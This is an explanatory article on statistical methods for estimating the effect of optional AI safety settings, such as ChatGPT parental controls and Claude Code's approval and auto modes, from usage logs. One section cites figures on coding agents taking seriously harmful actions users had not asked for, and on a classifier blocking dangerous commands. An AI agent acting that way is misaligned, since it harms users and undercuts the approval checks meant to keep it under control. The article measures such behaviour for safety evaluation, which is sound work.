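# Estimating the effect of a deployed AI safety measure from usage logs when users choose whether to use it

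## Why adopters and non-adopters of a safety measure cannot simply be compared

Many safety measures in AI products are settings that users choose to turn on. A parent links a teenager's chatbot account to their own, or a programmer tells a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code with some independence) to ask before it acts. The company's usage logs record who had the setting on and who later came to some harm. However, people who turn on a safety setting tend to differ from people who do not, often in ways that are related to harm but missing from the logs. Comparing the two groups' rates of harm therefore combines the effects of those differences with any effect of the setting.

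Statisticians call this kind of study observational, meaning that the researcher wants to learn about cause and effect but doesn't control who gets the treatment. Most of the theory comes from medicine, epidemiology and economics, where patients choose their drugs and workers choose their training courses. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) repeats Dorn's 1953 advice to anyone planning such a study, which was to ask how one would run it as a controlled experiment. For a software setting, the company would switch it on for a random half of its users, leave it off for the rest, and count the harm in each half. When the setting is optional, users sort themselves into the two groups, and how they do so can affect the comparison.

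### Who ends up with a safety setting

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent or guardian invites a teenager to connect their accounts, and the controls start once the teenager accepts (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). A teenager can also invite a parent. Once the accounts are linked, the teenager's account automatically gets extra content protections, such as less graphic material and less romantic or violent roleplay, and the parent can add quiet hours or remove voice mode, memory and image generation. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does so (OpenAI, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*).

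A linked account therefore belongs to a household where a parent knew about the controls and took the trouble to set them up, the teenager agreed, and neither has since backed out. Such parents may also keep a closer eye on their children in other ways, in which case linked teenagers would come to less harm even if the controls did nothing. But some parents will send the invitation because something has already gone wrong, and their children would make the linked group look worse than the rest. The logs record when a family linked its accounts but give little evidence of its reasons.

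Some protections for teenagers do not depend on such a choice. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a teen version of ChatGPT if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Families still choose whether to link a teenager's account to a parent's.

Coding agents show a similar pattern among adults. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the default settings required users to approve each action, but users could switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic attributes the increase to gradually growing trust, and partly to users configuring the product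 to suit their preferences. The users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since people who disliked the tool had presumably stopped using it by then.

So the sessions with manual approval, the safety measure here, came disproportionately from newcomers, who may well fare differently for other reasons. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had a model rate each user's expertise at the task. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users of intermediate skill or better. Expertise at a task differs from long experience with the tool, so the two findings do not prove that approval habits and outcomes have a common cause. If they do have one, a log comparison would set inexperienced people who approve each action against experienced people who do not, and manual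 approval would look less protective than it is. The experienced users in the February study also supervised the agent in a different way, relying less on manual approval but interrupting more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users.

By the spring of 2026, Claude Code had an opt-in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with manual approval, using sessions from May and June that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The classifier may have caused this difference. But the users who had opted in by June may also have been more skilled than the others or worked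 on projects where less could go wrong, and the two percentages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The same article reports a test that avoids this problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, differences between users who choose auto mode and those who don't cannot explain the result. The test measures how often each catches a dangerous command, but not how much harm auto mode prevents in ordinary work. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, so the users on those plans who approve commands by hand are now the ones who have made a choice.

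### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Statisticians use potential outcomes to say precisely what the log comparison gets wrong. Let A = 1 for a user who has the safety measure on and A = 0 for a user who does not. Let Y = 1 if the user suffers the harm in question within some period and Y = 0 otherwise. Each user has two potential outcomes: Y(1) is the outcome that user would have with the measure, and Y(0) is the outcome the same user would have over the same period without it. The effect of the measure on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the measure prevents the harm, 0 if it makes no difference, and +1 if it causes the harm.

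The logs contain Y(1) for adopters and Y(0) for everyone else, never both for the same user. Researchers therefore estimate averages over many users. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all eligible users, and the effect on adopters is the mean of the same difference over those who adopted the measure. These can differ. If a confirmation prompt helps careless people most but careful people are the ones who turn it on, the effect on adopters will be smaller than the average effect. This notation also works only if one user's outcome does not depend on other users' settings, which might not hold for two programmers who share a repository.

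The raw gap is the rate of harm among adopters minus the rate among the rest. With E for a mean and a vertical bar for "among users with", it is

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0].

Adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | A = 1], the rate of harm that adopters would have had without the measure, splits the gap in two:

{E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]}.

The first bracket is the effect on adopters. The second is what Ding calls selection bias, the difference in harm that would exist between the two groups if nobody had the measure. Confounding is the general name for this problem, in which a difference in outcomes comes from who the adopters are and not from the measure.

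Randomisation removes the second bracket. If a coin toss decides who gets the measure, the two groups have the same mean Y(0) apart from chance, and the raw gap estimates the average effect. Ding points out that this is a much stronger guarantee than similarity in the recorded variables, because the coin toss balances the potential outcomes themselves, including everything about the users that nobody recorded. When users choose for themselves, the second bracket can be large, and it can be positive or negative.

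### An invented example

In an invented example, a coding agent has an opt-in setting that makes it ask before it deletes files. Half of its 10,000 users turn the setting on. Within 30 days, 320 of the 5,000 adopters (6.4%) and 880 of the 5,000 non-adopters (17.6%) lose data. The raw difference, adopters minus non-adopters, is −11.2 percentage points.

The setting lowers the risk of data loss by four percentage points for each kind of user in the example, so the true effect is −0.040 both on average and among adopters. The remaining −0.072 of the raw gap is selection bias. If the company treated the whole gap as the setting's effect and switched the setting on for everybody, it would expect the overall loss rate to fall from 12% to 6.4%, but the rate would fall only to 10%.

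More than one situation could produce these figures. In case 1, the explanation is the user's workload, which the logs record. Half the users have a safe workload and half have a risky one, with long unattended jobs that rewrite and delete many files. People with risky workloads mostly leave the setting off, because an agent that stops to ask overnight will wait until somebody wakes up.

| Workload | Setting | Users | Users who lose data | Rate |
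|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | On | 4,000 | 160 | 4% |
| Safe | Off | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Risky | On | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |
| Risky | Off | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |

Within each workload the difference is four points, which is the true effect. The raw gap is larger because 80% of adopters have safe workloads, compared with 20% of non-adopters. The users in case 1 also differ in caution, which the logs do not record. Cautious users turn the setting on more often than other users with the same workload, but they are no less likely to lose data. A trait that affects uptake but not the outcome does not confound the comparison, so the analyst can ignore it.

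The calculation that recovers the effect is a weighted average. Let X stand for the recorded variables, here only the workload. The analyst takes the difference between adopters and others at each value of X, and averages those differences using the share of all users who have that value:

average effect = Σ {E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x]} × P(X = x), summed over the values x.

As Ding shows, the raw gap uses the same rates as the weighted average but weights each group's rates by that group's own mix. The weighted average applies a common mix to both groups, which here gives 0.5 × (−0.04) + 0.5 × (−0.04) = −0.04.

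This is valid under two conditions. First, there must be no confounding left among users with the same X, so that without the setting, adopters with a risky workload would have lost data as often as non-adopters with a risky workload did. Ding calls this assumption "fundamentally untestable", since it concerns outcomes that nobody observes. Second, there must be overlap, meaning that users with the same X include both adopters and non-adopters. If every user with a safe workload had turned the setting on, the analyst could not observe how such users fare without it. Overlap is harder to achieve when more variables are recorded. Twenty yes-or-no variables define over a million groups, many of which will contain only adopters, only non-adopters, or nobody.

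A common way to avoid having a large number of groups is to compare users with the same propensity score, which is the probability of uptake given the recorded variables X. In case 1 it is 0.8 for users with safe workloads and 0.2 for users with risky ones. Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the score in 1983. Their main result, which Ding proves in a few lines, is that if comparing users with the same X removes all confounding, then so does comparing users with the same score. The comparison therefore needs only a single number between 0 and 1, however many variables are recorded. Because the score depends only on X, it does not protect against confounding by a trait that the logs leave out.

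In case 2 the explanation is how cautious the user is, which the logs do not record. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the labels "safe" and "risky" become "cautious" and "incautious". Cautious users keep backups and read what the agent proposes before they let it continue. They lose data less often whether or not they have the setting, and they are also much more likely to turn it on. Both groups have the same mix of workloads, and workload does not affect losses.

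An analyst who adjusts for workload in case 2 gets −0.112 again. Using the propensity score doesn't help either, because workload does not predict uptake and everyone's score is 0.5. The analyst may mistakenly think the estimate is robust because it did not change after adjustment, but it did not change because workload is unrelated to the problem.

The size of the bias follows from a simple formula. Let b be the loss rate of incautious users without the setting, τ the effect of the setting, and γ the effect of caution on losses. Let p₁ be the share of cautious users among adopters and p₀ their share among the rest. The loss rate among adopters is then b + τ + γp₁, and the rate among the rest is b + γp₀. Subtracting the second from the first gives

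raw gap = τ + γ(p₁ − p₀).

The bias equals the trait's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference between the groups in the share of users who have the trait. In case 2, b is 0.20 and caution lowers the risk of loss by 12 percentage points. Cautious users make up 80% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters, so the bias is −0.12 × 0.6 = −0.072. Subtracting this from the raw difference of −0.112 leaves an effect of −0.040.

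This version of the formula holds for a two-valued trait with a constant effect. VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, derive it from a more general result that also covers estimates already adjusted for recorded variables. For those adjusted estimates, the simple formula requires γ to be the same with and without the treatment and at every value of X, and the difference in shares to be the same at every value of X. The general result doesn't need these restrictions, but the analyst must supply four pieces of information for every group of users with the same X, which is rarely practical.

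In one of VanderWeele and Arah's examples, a study of coronary artery disease, 67% of patients who had bypass surgery and 36% of patients on medication had relief from symptoms after six months, after adjustment for 74 recorded variables. To account for the whole 31-point gap, a hidden trait would have to raise the chance of relief by 51.7 percentage points and be 60 points more common among the surgical patients. VanderWeele and Arah think this unlikely, and 74 variables do seem unlikely to have missed so strong a trait. But in the invented example, a trait with the same 60-point difference in shares produces nearly two thirds of the gap while changing the risk by only 12 points. For a rarer harm, the gap would usually be smaller in absolute terms, so a weaker trait could account for all of it.

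The formula alone cannot correct the estimate, because the logs contain neither γ nor the two shares, and other values fit the same data. Suppose that 90% of adopters and 10% of non-adopters are cautious, that caution lowers the risk by 14 percentage points, and that the setting has no effect. The loss rates are again 6.4% and 17.6%, and the bias of −0.14 × 0.8 = −0.112 accounts for the entire gap between them.

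The recorded data are enough to estimate the effect in case 1 but not in case 2. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under further conditions, imperfect measurements of the hidden trait, called proxies, can make up for its absence from the data. An analyst who has only the raw gap cannot tell which case holds. Logs from ten million users would not help, because both cases would still give 6.4% and 17.6%, only measured more precisely.

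## Defining the effect and building the dataset from logs

Before adjusting for differences between users, an analyst has to decide exactly what to compare. Epidemiologists often do this by describing the randomised trial that would answer the question, called the target trial, and then reproducing each part of it as closely as the data allow. This method, target trial emulation, is meant to prevent errors that researchers introduce when they decide whom to include and when to start follow-up. It does not remove confounding. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from design choices like these.

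The table below applies the method to the invented example of a setting that makes a coding agent ask before it deletes files. Its rows follow the template in Fu's *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data* (2023).

| Decision | Randomised trial | Version built from logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Users who have never had the setting on and who ran the agent in the past 30 days | The same |
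| Comparison | Turning the setting on today, or leaving it off today | The same, according to the settings log |
| Assignment | A coin toss | The user's own choice, with adjustment for what the logs contain from before that day |
| Start of follow-up | The coin toss | The end of that day, for both groups |
| Length of follow-up | 30 days | The same |
| Outcome | Loss of a file that the user wanted to keep | A loss that a classifier finds in the session records |
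| Effect | The average effect over eligible users | The same |

### Eligibility, treatment and unit

The analyst should include only users who have not had the setting on before. Hansford and colleagues illustrate why with hormone therapy. An observational study compared women already taking hormones with women who were not and found less heart disease among the users, but a later randomised trial found more. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who didn't, they also found an increase. Women who developed heart disease soon after starting were less likely to be among the current users, which had made the therapy look safer than it was. Similarly, some people who turned on a safety setting in January and lost files in February will have abandoned the agent by March, so the users who still have the setting on in March will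 tend to be those who fared well with it.

Eligibility can depend only on facts from before follow-up starts. Requiring ten sessions in the following month, for example, would exclude people who hardly use the agent, but it could also exclude any users who leave because the confirmation prompts annoy them. Those users would be missing only from the group that had the prompts turned on.

The analyst also has to define what it means to have the measure on. A linked ChatGPT account, for example, can have many combinations of settings, because OpenAI lets parents change the defaults. Fu describes a similar problem with studies of body mass index, which a patient can lower through diet, surgery or drugs, and these may affect health quite differently. The analyst can estimate the effect of linking, whatever settings families then choose, or a narrower effect, such as that of linking and scheduling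 quiet hours on the same day. The narrower definition gives a clearer answer but leaves fewer users to compare.

After a family links its accounts, safety notifications can take a few hours to become available, and some setting changes apply only to new conversations. Follow-up should still start at the time of linking, because any family that links its accounts will go through the same delay.

The effect of turning a measure on also differs from the effect of keeping it on for 30 days. To estimate the effect of keeping it on, the analyst has to stop following people when they switch the measure off, then correct for how they differ from people who keep it on. Fu notes that this requires data on confounders throughout follow-up as well as at the start. Estimating the effect of turning the measure on requires only the data from the start, and this is usually the effect a company wants to know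 when it considers encouraging uptake.

The unit of analysis should normally be the user, not the session. Users can change an agent's approval mode from one session to the next and may turn the measure on only for dangerous jobs, so a comparison of sessions could mix the measure's effect with the risk of the job. The measure may also change the number of sessions. If frequent prompts lead people to split one long job into three short ones, the rate of harm per session falls even though they lose just as many files. Counting the users who are harmed within 30 days avoids the distortion from splitting jobs.

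If the data contain several records per user, the analyst must not treat them as independent. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, resamples whole users when calculating the margin of error. For parental controls, it makes sense to resample families, since one parent can link several teenagers.

### When follow-up starts

In a randomised trial, follow-up starts for each person at random assignment. Usage logs don't record an equivalent starting point, and analysts often make the mistake of grouping users by what they did after follow-up began. Suppose a company releases the confirmation setting on 1 March. An analyst adds up data losses from 1 to 30 March and counts anyone who turned the setting on during that period as an adopter. Ana and Ben both plan to turn it on when they start a new project on 16 March.

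| Date | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Counting starts, setting off | Counting starts, setting off |
| 9 March | Works without a loss | Loses files and gives up the agent |
| 16 March | Turns the setting on | Would have turned the setting on |
| 30 March | Adopter without a loss | Non-adopter with a loss |

Ana had no protection for the first 15 days, but the analyst counts those days as time under the measure. Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time because nobody in the adopter group can suffer the outcome during it. Anyone who suffered the outcome before adopting, like Ben, ended up in the non-adopter group.

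The resulting bias can be large. Suppose the setting has no effect, and half of 10,000 users plan to enable it on 16 March. Every user has a 4% risk of losing files in the first half of the month, and those who don't lose files then have a 4% risk in the second half. Anyone who loses files stops using the agent. Of the 5,000 users who plan to enable the setting, 200 lose files before they can do so. The other 4,800 enable it, and 192 of them (4.0%) lose files afterwards. The non-adopters are those 200 users plus the 5,000 who did not plan to enable the setting, 392 of whom lose files during the month. Their loss rate is therefore 592 out of 5,200, or 11.4%, so the setting appears to prevent nearly two thirds of losses. If the analyst instead starts counting on 16 March for everyone who has not yet lost files, both groups have the same loss rate, 192 out of 4,800.

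The error can also make a measure look worse than it is. If people turn the setting on because they lost files, a count for the whole month includes those earlier losses in the total for people who used the setting.

Hansford and colleagues give several medical examples using the hazard ratio, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other. For a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. An analysis of the same treatment that followed the design of a trial gave 1.12, in line with the actual trial. Older studies of statins, which had immortal time and also included existing users, reported that long-term users had about a quarter of non-users' odds of lung cancer. A later study that emulated a trial found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02, or practically no effect.

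Unlike adopters, people who never turn the setting on have no obvious starting date, so Fu recommends a sequence of trials. For each day, the analyst takes all eligible users, separates those who turned the setting on that day from those who did not, and follows both groups for 30 days. Ana is a non-adopter in the trials starting from 1 to 15 March and an adopter in the 16 March trial. Ben is a non-adopter in the trials before the 9th, and the analyst correctly counts the loss as one that happened without the setting. The analyst then pools the trials, again treating all of a user's appearances as related.

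In the earlier trials, Ana turns the setting on partway through follow-up. If Ana stays in the non-adopter group, the analyst estimates the effect of turning the setting on today compared with not turning it on today. This effect will usually be smaller than the effect compared with never having the setting on. To estimate the effect compared with never having it on, the analyst can stop following Ana in those trials on 16 March and give more weight to similar users who still have the setting off.

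Some policies give people time to comply, such as "turn the setting on within a week of signing up", so nobody can tell on the first day who will follow them. The analyst can make two copies of each user, assign one to the policy and the other to leaving the setting off, and stop following each copy once the user's behaviour no longer fits its assignment. Weights then correct for differences between the users who drop out of a group in this way and those who remain. Hansford and colleagues report that this method gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.96 for shorter against longer chemotherapy in colon cancer, the same as in a randomised trial. Grouping patients by how long their treatment eventually lasted gave 3.33.

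### Recording predictors and proxies before uptake

The analyst should adjust only for data from before uptake or, for non-adopters, from before the start of the same daily trial. This applies to the recorded variables X and to both kinds of proxy for a hidden trait. An uptake-side proxy, Z, has no effect of its own on the outcome, and neither the measure nor Z affects an outcome-side proxy, W.

Suppose X included the number of files the agent deleted during follow-up. The confirmation setting works by preventing deletions, so comparing adopters with non-adopters who had the same number of deletions would hide much of its effect. A count of the user's complaints from the month before uptake might serve as W, the outcome-side proxy. A count from the month after would not qualify, because it would partly reflect the setting's effect.

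Tribbia's simulation gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using later data. It covers 100,000 simulated users of a language model over 26 weeks, with a known effect of the model's quality on how much they use it. Because the model is better at some tasks than others, Tribbia calculates the quality each user experiences from the mix of tasks they do. When the task mix was measured over the first seven weeks and then held fixed, the method recovered about 87% of the true effect. When the mix was continually updated, so that it could itself respond to the model's quality, the method recovered 62%. Fixing the mix after only three weeks gave 78%, because a short record measures habits less precisely. These percentages depend on how Tribbia built the data, but the trade-off also applies to real logs, where a longer history describes users better but excludes more newcomers.

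### When the measure changes what the logs record

The steps so far assume that the logs record harm equally well in both groups. Suppose the confirmation setting has no effect and 6% of users lose files either way. The prompts leave a clear record of each deletion, so a classifier that reads the session records detects 80% of losses when the setting is on and 50% when it is off.

| | Setting on | Setting off |
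|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Users who lose files | 300 (6%) | 300 (6%) |
| Share of losses detected | 80% | 50% |
| Losses in the dataset | 240 (4.8%) | 150 (3.0%) |

The setting appears to raise the loss rate by 1.8 percentage points. Even if it prevented a third of all losses, it would still look slightly harmful, with 160 detected losses against 150. It would look beneficial in this dataset only if it prevented more than 37.5% of losses.

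Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, call this detection bias and note that it can also occur in randomised trials, whenever knowledge of the treatment changes how people look for the outcome. In one of their examples, patients who start statins may see doctors more often and so have more chances to be diagnosed with diabetes. A treatment can even change the recorded outcome and the true outcome in opposite directions. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, mention medical programmes that improve patients' health but raise their medical costs, which some algorithms use as a measure of poor health.

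Adjusting better for differences between users does not help. A prognostic score uses the recorded variables to summarise a user's risk of harm without the measure. In the example, adopters and non-adopters with the same score would still have detection rates of 80% and 50%. Proxies correct for hidden differences between the groups, but both groups here lose files equally often, so there are none to correct, and assigning the measure at random would have produced the same table.

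Several features of AI products could cause detection bias. A filter may write a flag to the log each time it blocks something, so a count of flags will rise when users turn the filter on. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval counted harmful actions among sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, and it would be misleading if the pipeline was more likely to flag harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. In a study of parental controls, alerts to parents cannot serve as the outcome, because unlinked accounts never generate them. Alerts also miss some of the harm on linked accounts. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts.

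A difference in how closely the company examines the two groups is a warning sign. Fu suggests comparing how many measurements each group has during follow-up, which for AI logs could mean the number of conversations per user that a classifier or human reviewer examined. The company can also check a harm that the measure cannot affect. If that harm also appears more often among adopters, something other than the measure's effect is responsible, which could be either confounding or a difference in detection. Núñez and Matthews stress that the company must detect this second harm by the same route as the first. For instance, a harm that users report to customer support would reveal little about a classifier that reads session records.

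The best remedy is to choose an outcome that the company detects in the same way for everyone. If that isn't possible, people can label a random sample of users from each group by reading their full records, ideally without knowing who had the measure on. The sample has to include users the classifier did not flag, because the missed losses are among them.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, explains how to use such labels. To estimate a group's rate, the analyst takes the classifier's average result and adds a correction, which is the average of the true outcome minus the classifier's result in the labelled sample. In the example, the classifier's rate is too low by 1.2 points with the setting on and by 3.0 points with it off, so adding each group's own correction gives 6% in both. If the analyst pools the samples and adds the same correction to both groups, the correction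 cancels out of the comparison and leaves a bias of 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 points. Mozer shows that more labels do not reduce this bias.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) offers a statistical model for correcting labels produced by language models, but it assumes that error rates are the same for treated and untreated cases, so it would not solve this problem. Correcting each group separately can require reading many logs when the harm is rare. If one user in a thousand comes to harm, a random sample of 1,000 users contains about one harmed user. Mozer recommends labelling more users where the classifier's errors vary most, which works as long as the analyst knows each user's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

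Labelling cannot identify harm that the logs don't record. Quiet hours block a teenager's access to ChatGPT at set times, and the teenager may turn to another chatbot or open a second account. Signs of this include a sharp fall in use just after a family starts using quiet hours, or new accounts on the same device. Where privacy rules allow, the analyst can combine accounts that probably belong to one person. Otherwise the estimate covers only harm on the original account, and the analyst would need to survey families to learn about the rest.

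### Changes during follow-up

Some users stop using the product before the 30 days end. This matters most when the two groups leave at different rates or for different reasons, so the analyst should plot departures by day for each group. If people tend to leave after a loss that the logs don't record, an analysis of those who stay will understate the harm. *Observational studies of treatment effectiveness in neurology* recommends keeping patients in the group they started in even if their treatment later changes, or accounting for the factors that lead people to stop.

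Neither step supplies the missing outcomes. The analyst can give extra weight to people who stayed and whose records before uptake resembled those of the leavers, but this assumes that the two groups fared alike. The analyst can also calculate the lowest and highest possible loss rates. If 500 of 5,000 adopters leave and 180 of the remaining 4,500 lose files, the loss rate among all adopters lies between 3.6%, if no leaver lost any, and 13.6%, if all of them did. Some departures can be avoided by restricting who is eligible for the study. For example, OpenAI removes parental controls once it identifies an account holder as 18 or older, so a study of those controls could include only teenagers who will stay under 18 throughout follow-up.

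An account may also have several users. Signs of this include overlapping sessions in different places and abrupt changes of language or subject. A parental control on a shared account may apply to a parent's conversations as well as a teenager's, which makes its effect on the teenager harder to detect. The analyst can exclude accounts that looked shared before follow-up started, or keep them and describe the result as an effect on accounts. Excluding accounts that begin to look shared later would again select users by what happened after uptake.

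Model updates can change the risk of harm for everyone. If a safer model arrives in the same week as a campaign that encourages people to turn the measure on, adopters will have spent more of their follow-up with the safer model than non-adopters. A sudden change in harm in both groups on the release date suggests this problem. In Tribbia's simulation, which included three model versions, an analysis that ignored the versions recovered only 63% of the true effect. Daily trials largely prevent the problem, because adopters and non-adopters in the same trial get the same updates at the same time. The problem remains if an update reaches one group first, which might happen if people who try new settings also sign up for early access to new models. The analyst should therefore record which version each user had and compare users on the same one.

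Even a correct estimate may combine a large effect under the old model with a small effect under the new one. If there are enough users, the analyst can check for this by estimating the effect separately for each version. The classifier that labels the outcome can also change. Mozer warns that providers often update language models without notice, so the analyst should store the session records and score them all with one version of the classifier.

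## Prognostic scores: when recorded predictors of harm are enough

A prognostic score summarises how the recorded variables, X, predict harm, so the analyst can match users on the score instead of on every variable. The propensity score serves the same purpose but summarises how X predicts uptake.

### Hansen's definition

The modern theory comes from Hansen (2008), in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*. A function s(X) of the recorded variables is a prognostic score if

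Y(0) ⊥ X | s(X),

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among users with the same". In other words, once the analyst knows a user's score, the rest of the user's record gives no further information about what would happen to that user without the safety measure.

The full record X meets this definition trivially, but a useful score is a much shorter summary. For a yes-or-no harm, the risk without the measure, P(Y(0) = 1 | X), is always a prognostic score, because a single probability completely describes such an outcome. In case 1 of the invented example, this score is 0.20 for users with risky workloads and 0.08 for users with safe ones. Suppose the logs also record each user's operating system (one of three) and plan (one of two), neither of which affects losses. The records would then divide users into 12 groups, but the score would still take only two values.

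For an outcome such as hours of lost work, two groups with the same average can differ in how often they suffer a disaster. Researchers often ignore this and use "prognostic score" to mean the expected outcome without treatment, as *Assignment-Control Plots* (2021) points out. Cerqua (2026), in *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons*, does so deliberately. This looser definition is good enough for estimating average effects.

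Before Hansen's paper, Miettinen proposed a similar idea in 1976, the "confounder score", which is calculated by regressing disease on the confounders and the exposure, then setting the exposure to one value for everybody. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), Hansen's score leaves out the exposure. Analysts usually do this by fitting the score only to people who did not get the treatment.

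### Why users with the same score are comparable

Hansen's theorem starts from the assumption that no confounding of Y(0) remains among users with the same record:

Y(0) ⊥ A | X.

It concludes that none remains among users with the same score:

Y(0) ⊥ A | s(X).

For a yes-or-no harm, the proof takes four steps.

1. Consider users with the same record x. By the assumption, the adopters and non-adopters among them have the same risk without the measure, so P(Y(0) = 1 | A = a, X = x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) whether a is 0 or 1.
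2. By the definition of the score, this risk depends on x only through s(x). All records with the score s therefore have the same risk, which can be written q(s).
3. Now consider everyone in group a whose score is s. These people can have many different records, and their overall risk is a weighted average of the risks for each record: P(Y(0) = 1 | A = a, s(X) = s) = Σ P(Y(0) = 1 | A = a, X = x) × P(X = x | A = a, s(X) = s), summed over the records x that have the score s.
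4. By steps 1 and 2, every risk in that sum equals q(s). The weights add up to 1, so the average is also q(s), for adopters and non-adopters alike.

The weights in step 3 can differ between adopters and non-adopters. For example, adopters with a score of 0.20 might mostly use one operating system, while non-adopters with the same score mostly use another. The different weights don't change the average when every number in it is the same.

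*Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (Wu and Fukumizu, 2021) gives a more general proof that covers any kind of outcome. The proof uses a rule of probability called contraction. If Y(0) is independent of X given the score, and independent of A given the score and X, then it is independent of A and X together given the score. The first condition holds by the definition of the score, and the second follows from the assumption about confounding because X determines s(X).

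### From the score to an effect

The theorem lets the analyst use non-adopters with the same score to estimate what would have happened to adopters without the measure. This gives

effect on adopters = Σ {E[Y | A = 1, s(X) = s] − E[Y | A = 0, s(X) = s]} × P(s(X) = s | A = 1), summed over the values s.

In case 1, 80% of adopters have safe workloads and 20% have risky ones. Without the setting, 10.4% of adopters would have lost data (0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 20%). With it, 6.4% did, so the effect on adopters is −4.0 percentage points.

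Nguyen and Debray (2019) prove in *The use of prognostic scores for causal inference with general treatment regimes* that this formula is correct even if the measure helps some people more than others. The formula also needs overlap in only one direction, meaning that every score found among adopters must also occur among non-adopters, but not the reverse.

The average effect is harder to estimate because it also depends on how non-adopters would have fared with the measure, and two users with the same risk without the measure can have different risks with it. Suppose 2,000 users all have a 20% risk of losing data without the setting. Half run jobs in which the agent deletes files, and the setting lowers their risk to 10%. The other half could lose data only through failed transfers, which the setting doesn't prevent. The logs record the type of job, but all 2,000 users have the same prognostic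 score.

If 80% of users with deletion jobs and 20% of users with transfer jobs turn the setting on, 120 of the 1,000 adopters lose data, compared with 200 of the 1,000 non-adopters. The difference of eight percentage points is the correct effect for adopters, 80% of whom have their risk reduced by ten points. But the average reduction across all 2,000 users is only five points, so a company that used the eight-point figure to predict the effect of turning the setting on for everyone would overestimate it.

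One remedy is to add a second score for Y(1), the risk with the measure. Users with deletion jobs then score 20% without the measure and 10% with it, while users with transfer jobs score 20% on both. Comparing users who match on both scores gives effects of −0.10 and 0, which average to the correct −0.05. The analyst must now also assume that no confounding of Y(1) remains given X, and overlap must hold in both directions. Nguyen and Debray prove that the analyst can instead match on the original score and whatever variable changes the size of the effect, here the type of job.

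Hahn and Herren (2022), in *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects*, discuss a similar pair, the risk without treatment and the effect itself. They acknowledge that this seems circular, since the effect is what the analyst wants to estimate, but the analyst needs to know only which groups have different effects, not how large the effects are.

A single score is enough to estimate the average effect if the measure has the same effect on all users with the same score. The effect can still vary from one score to another. If a setting halves everybody's risk, it lowers risk by ten percentage points at a score of 0.20 and by four at 0.08, and the analyst can average the two. Hahn and Herren's results also allow the effect to differ somewhat among users with the same score, provided that the differences are unrelated to who turns the measure on.

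### Comparison with the propensity score

Among users with the same propensity score, adopters and non-adopters have the same mix of recorded characteristics. The analyst can therefore use one propensity score for every harm in the logs and for both potential outcomes. Among users with the same prognostic score, the mix can still differ between adopters and non-adopters, but the differences are irrelevant to the one harm the score was built for. An analyst who has built a score for data loss needs another one to study leaked passwords.

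The prognostic score ignores variables that affect uptake but not harm. Hahn and Herren call these variables instruments and show that adjusting for them tends to make an estimate less precise. In one of their simulated examples, a recorded variable with 20 values determines both the chance of treatment and the expected outcome. They compared four ways of grouping people, and all four gave the right effect on average. Grouping by prognostic score gave the most precise estimates, and grouping by propensity score the least.

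The prognostic score can also help when overlap fails. Suppose a company switches a setting on for all free accounts and for no paid ones. The propensity score is then 1 for every free user and 0 for every paid user, so the analyst can't match any adopter to a non-adopter with the same propensity score. But if free and paid users with the same workload would lose data equally often without the setting, they have the same prognostic score, and the analyst can compare them.

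Wu and Fukumizu (2022), in *β-Intact-VAE*, give a mathematical example of this. Treatment depends on whether a variable X, plus a limited amount of noise, is above zero, while the outcome depends only on how far X is from zero. People far above zero always get the treatment and people equally far below never do, yet both groups have the same prognosis. A score that balances X itself could not help here, because it can overlap between treated and untreated people only if X does.

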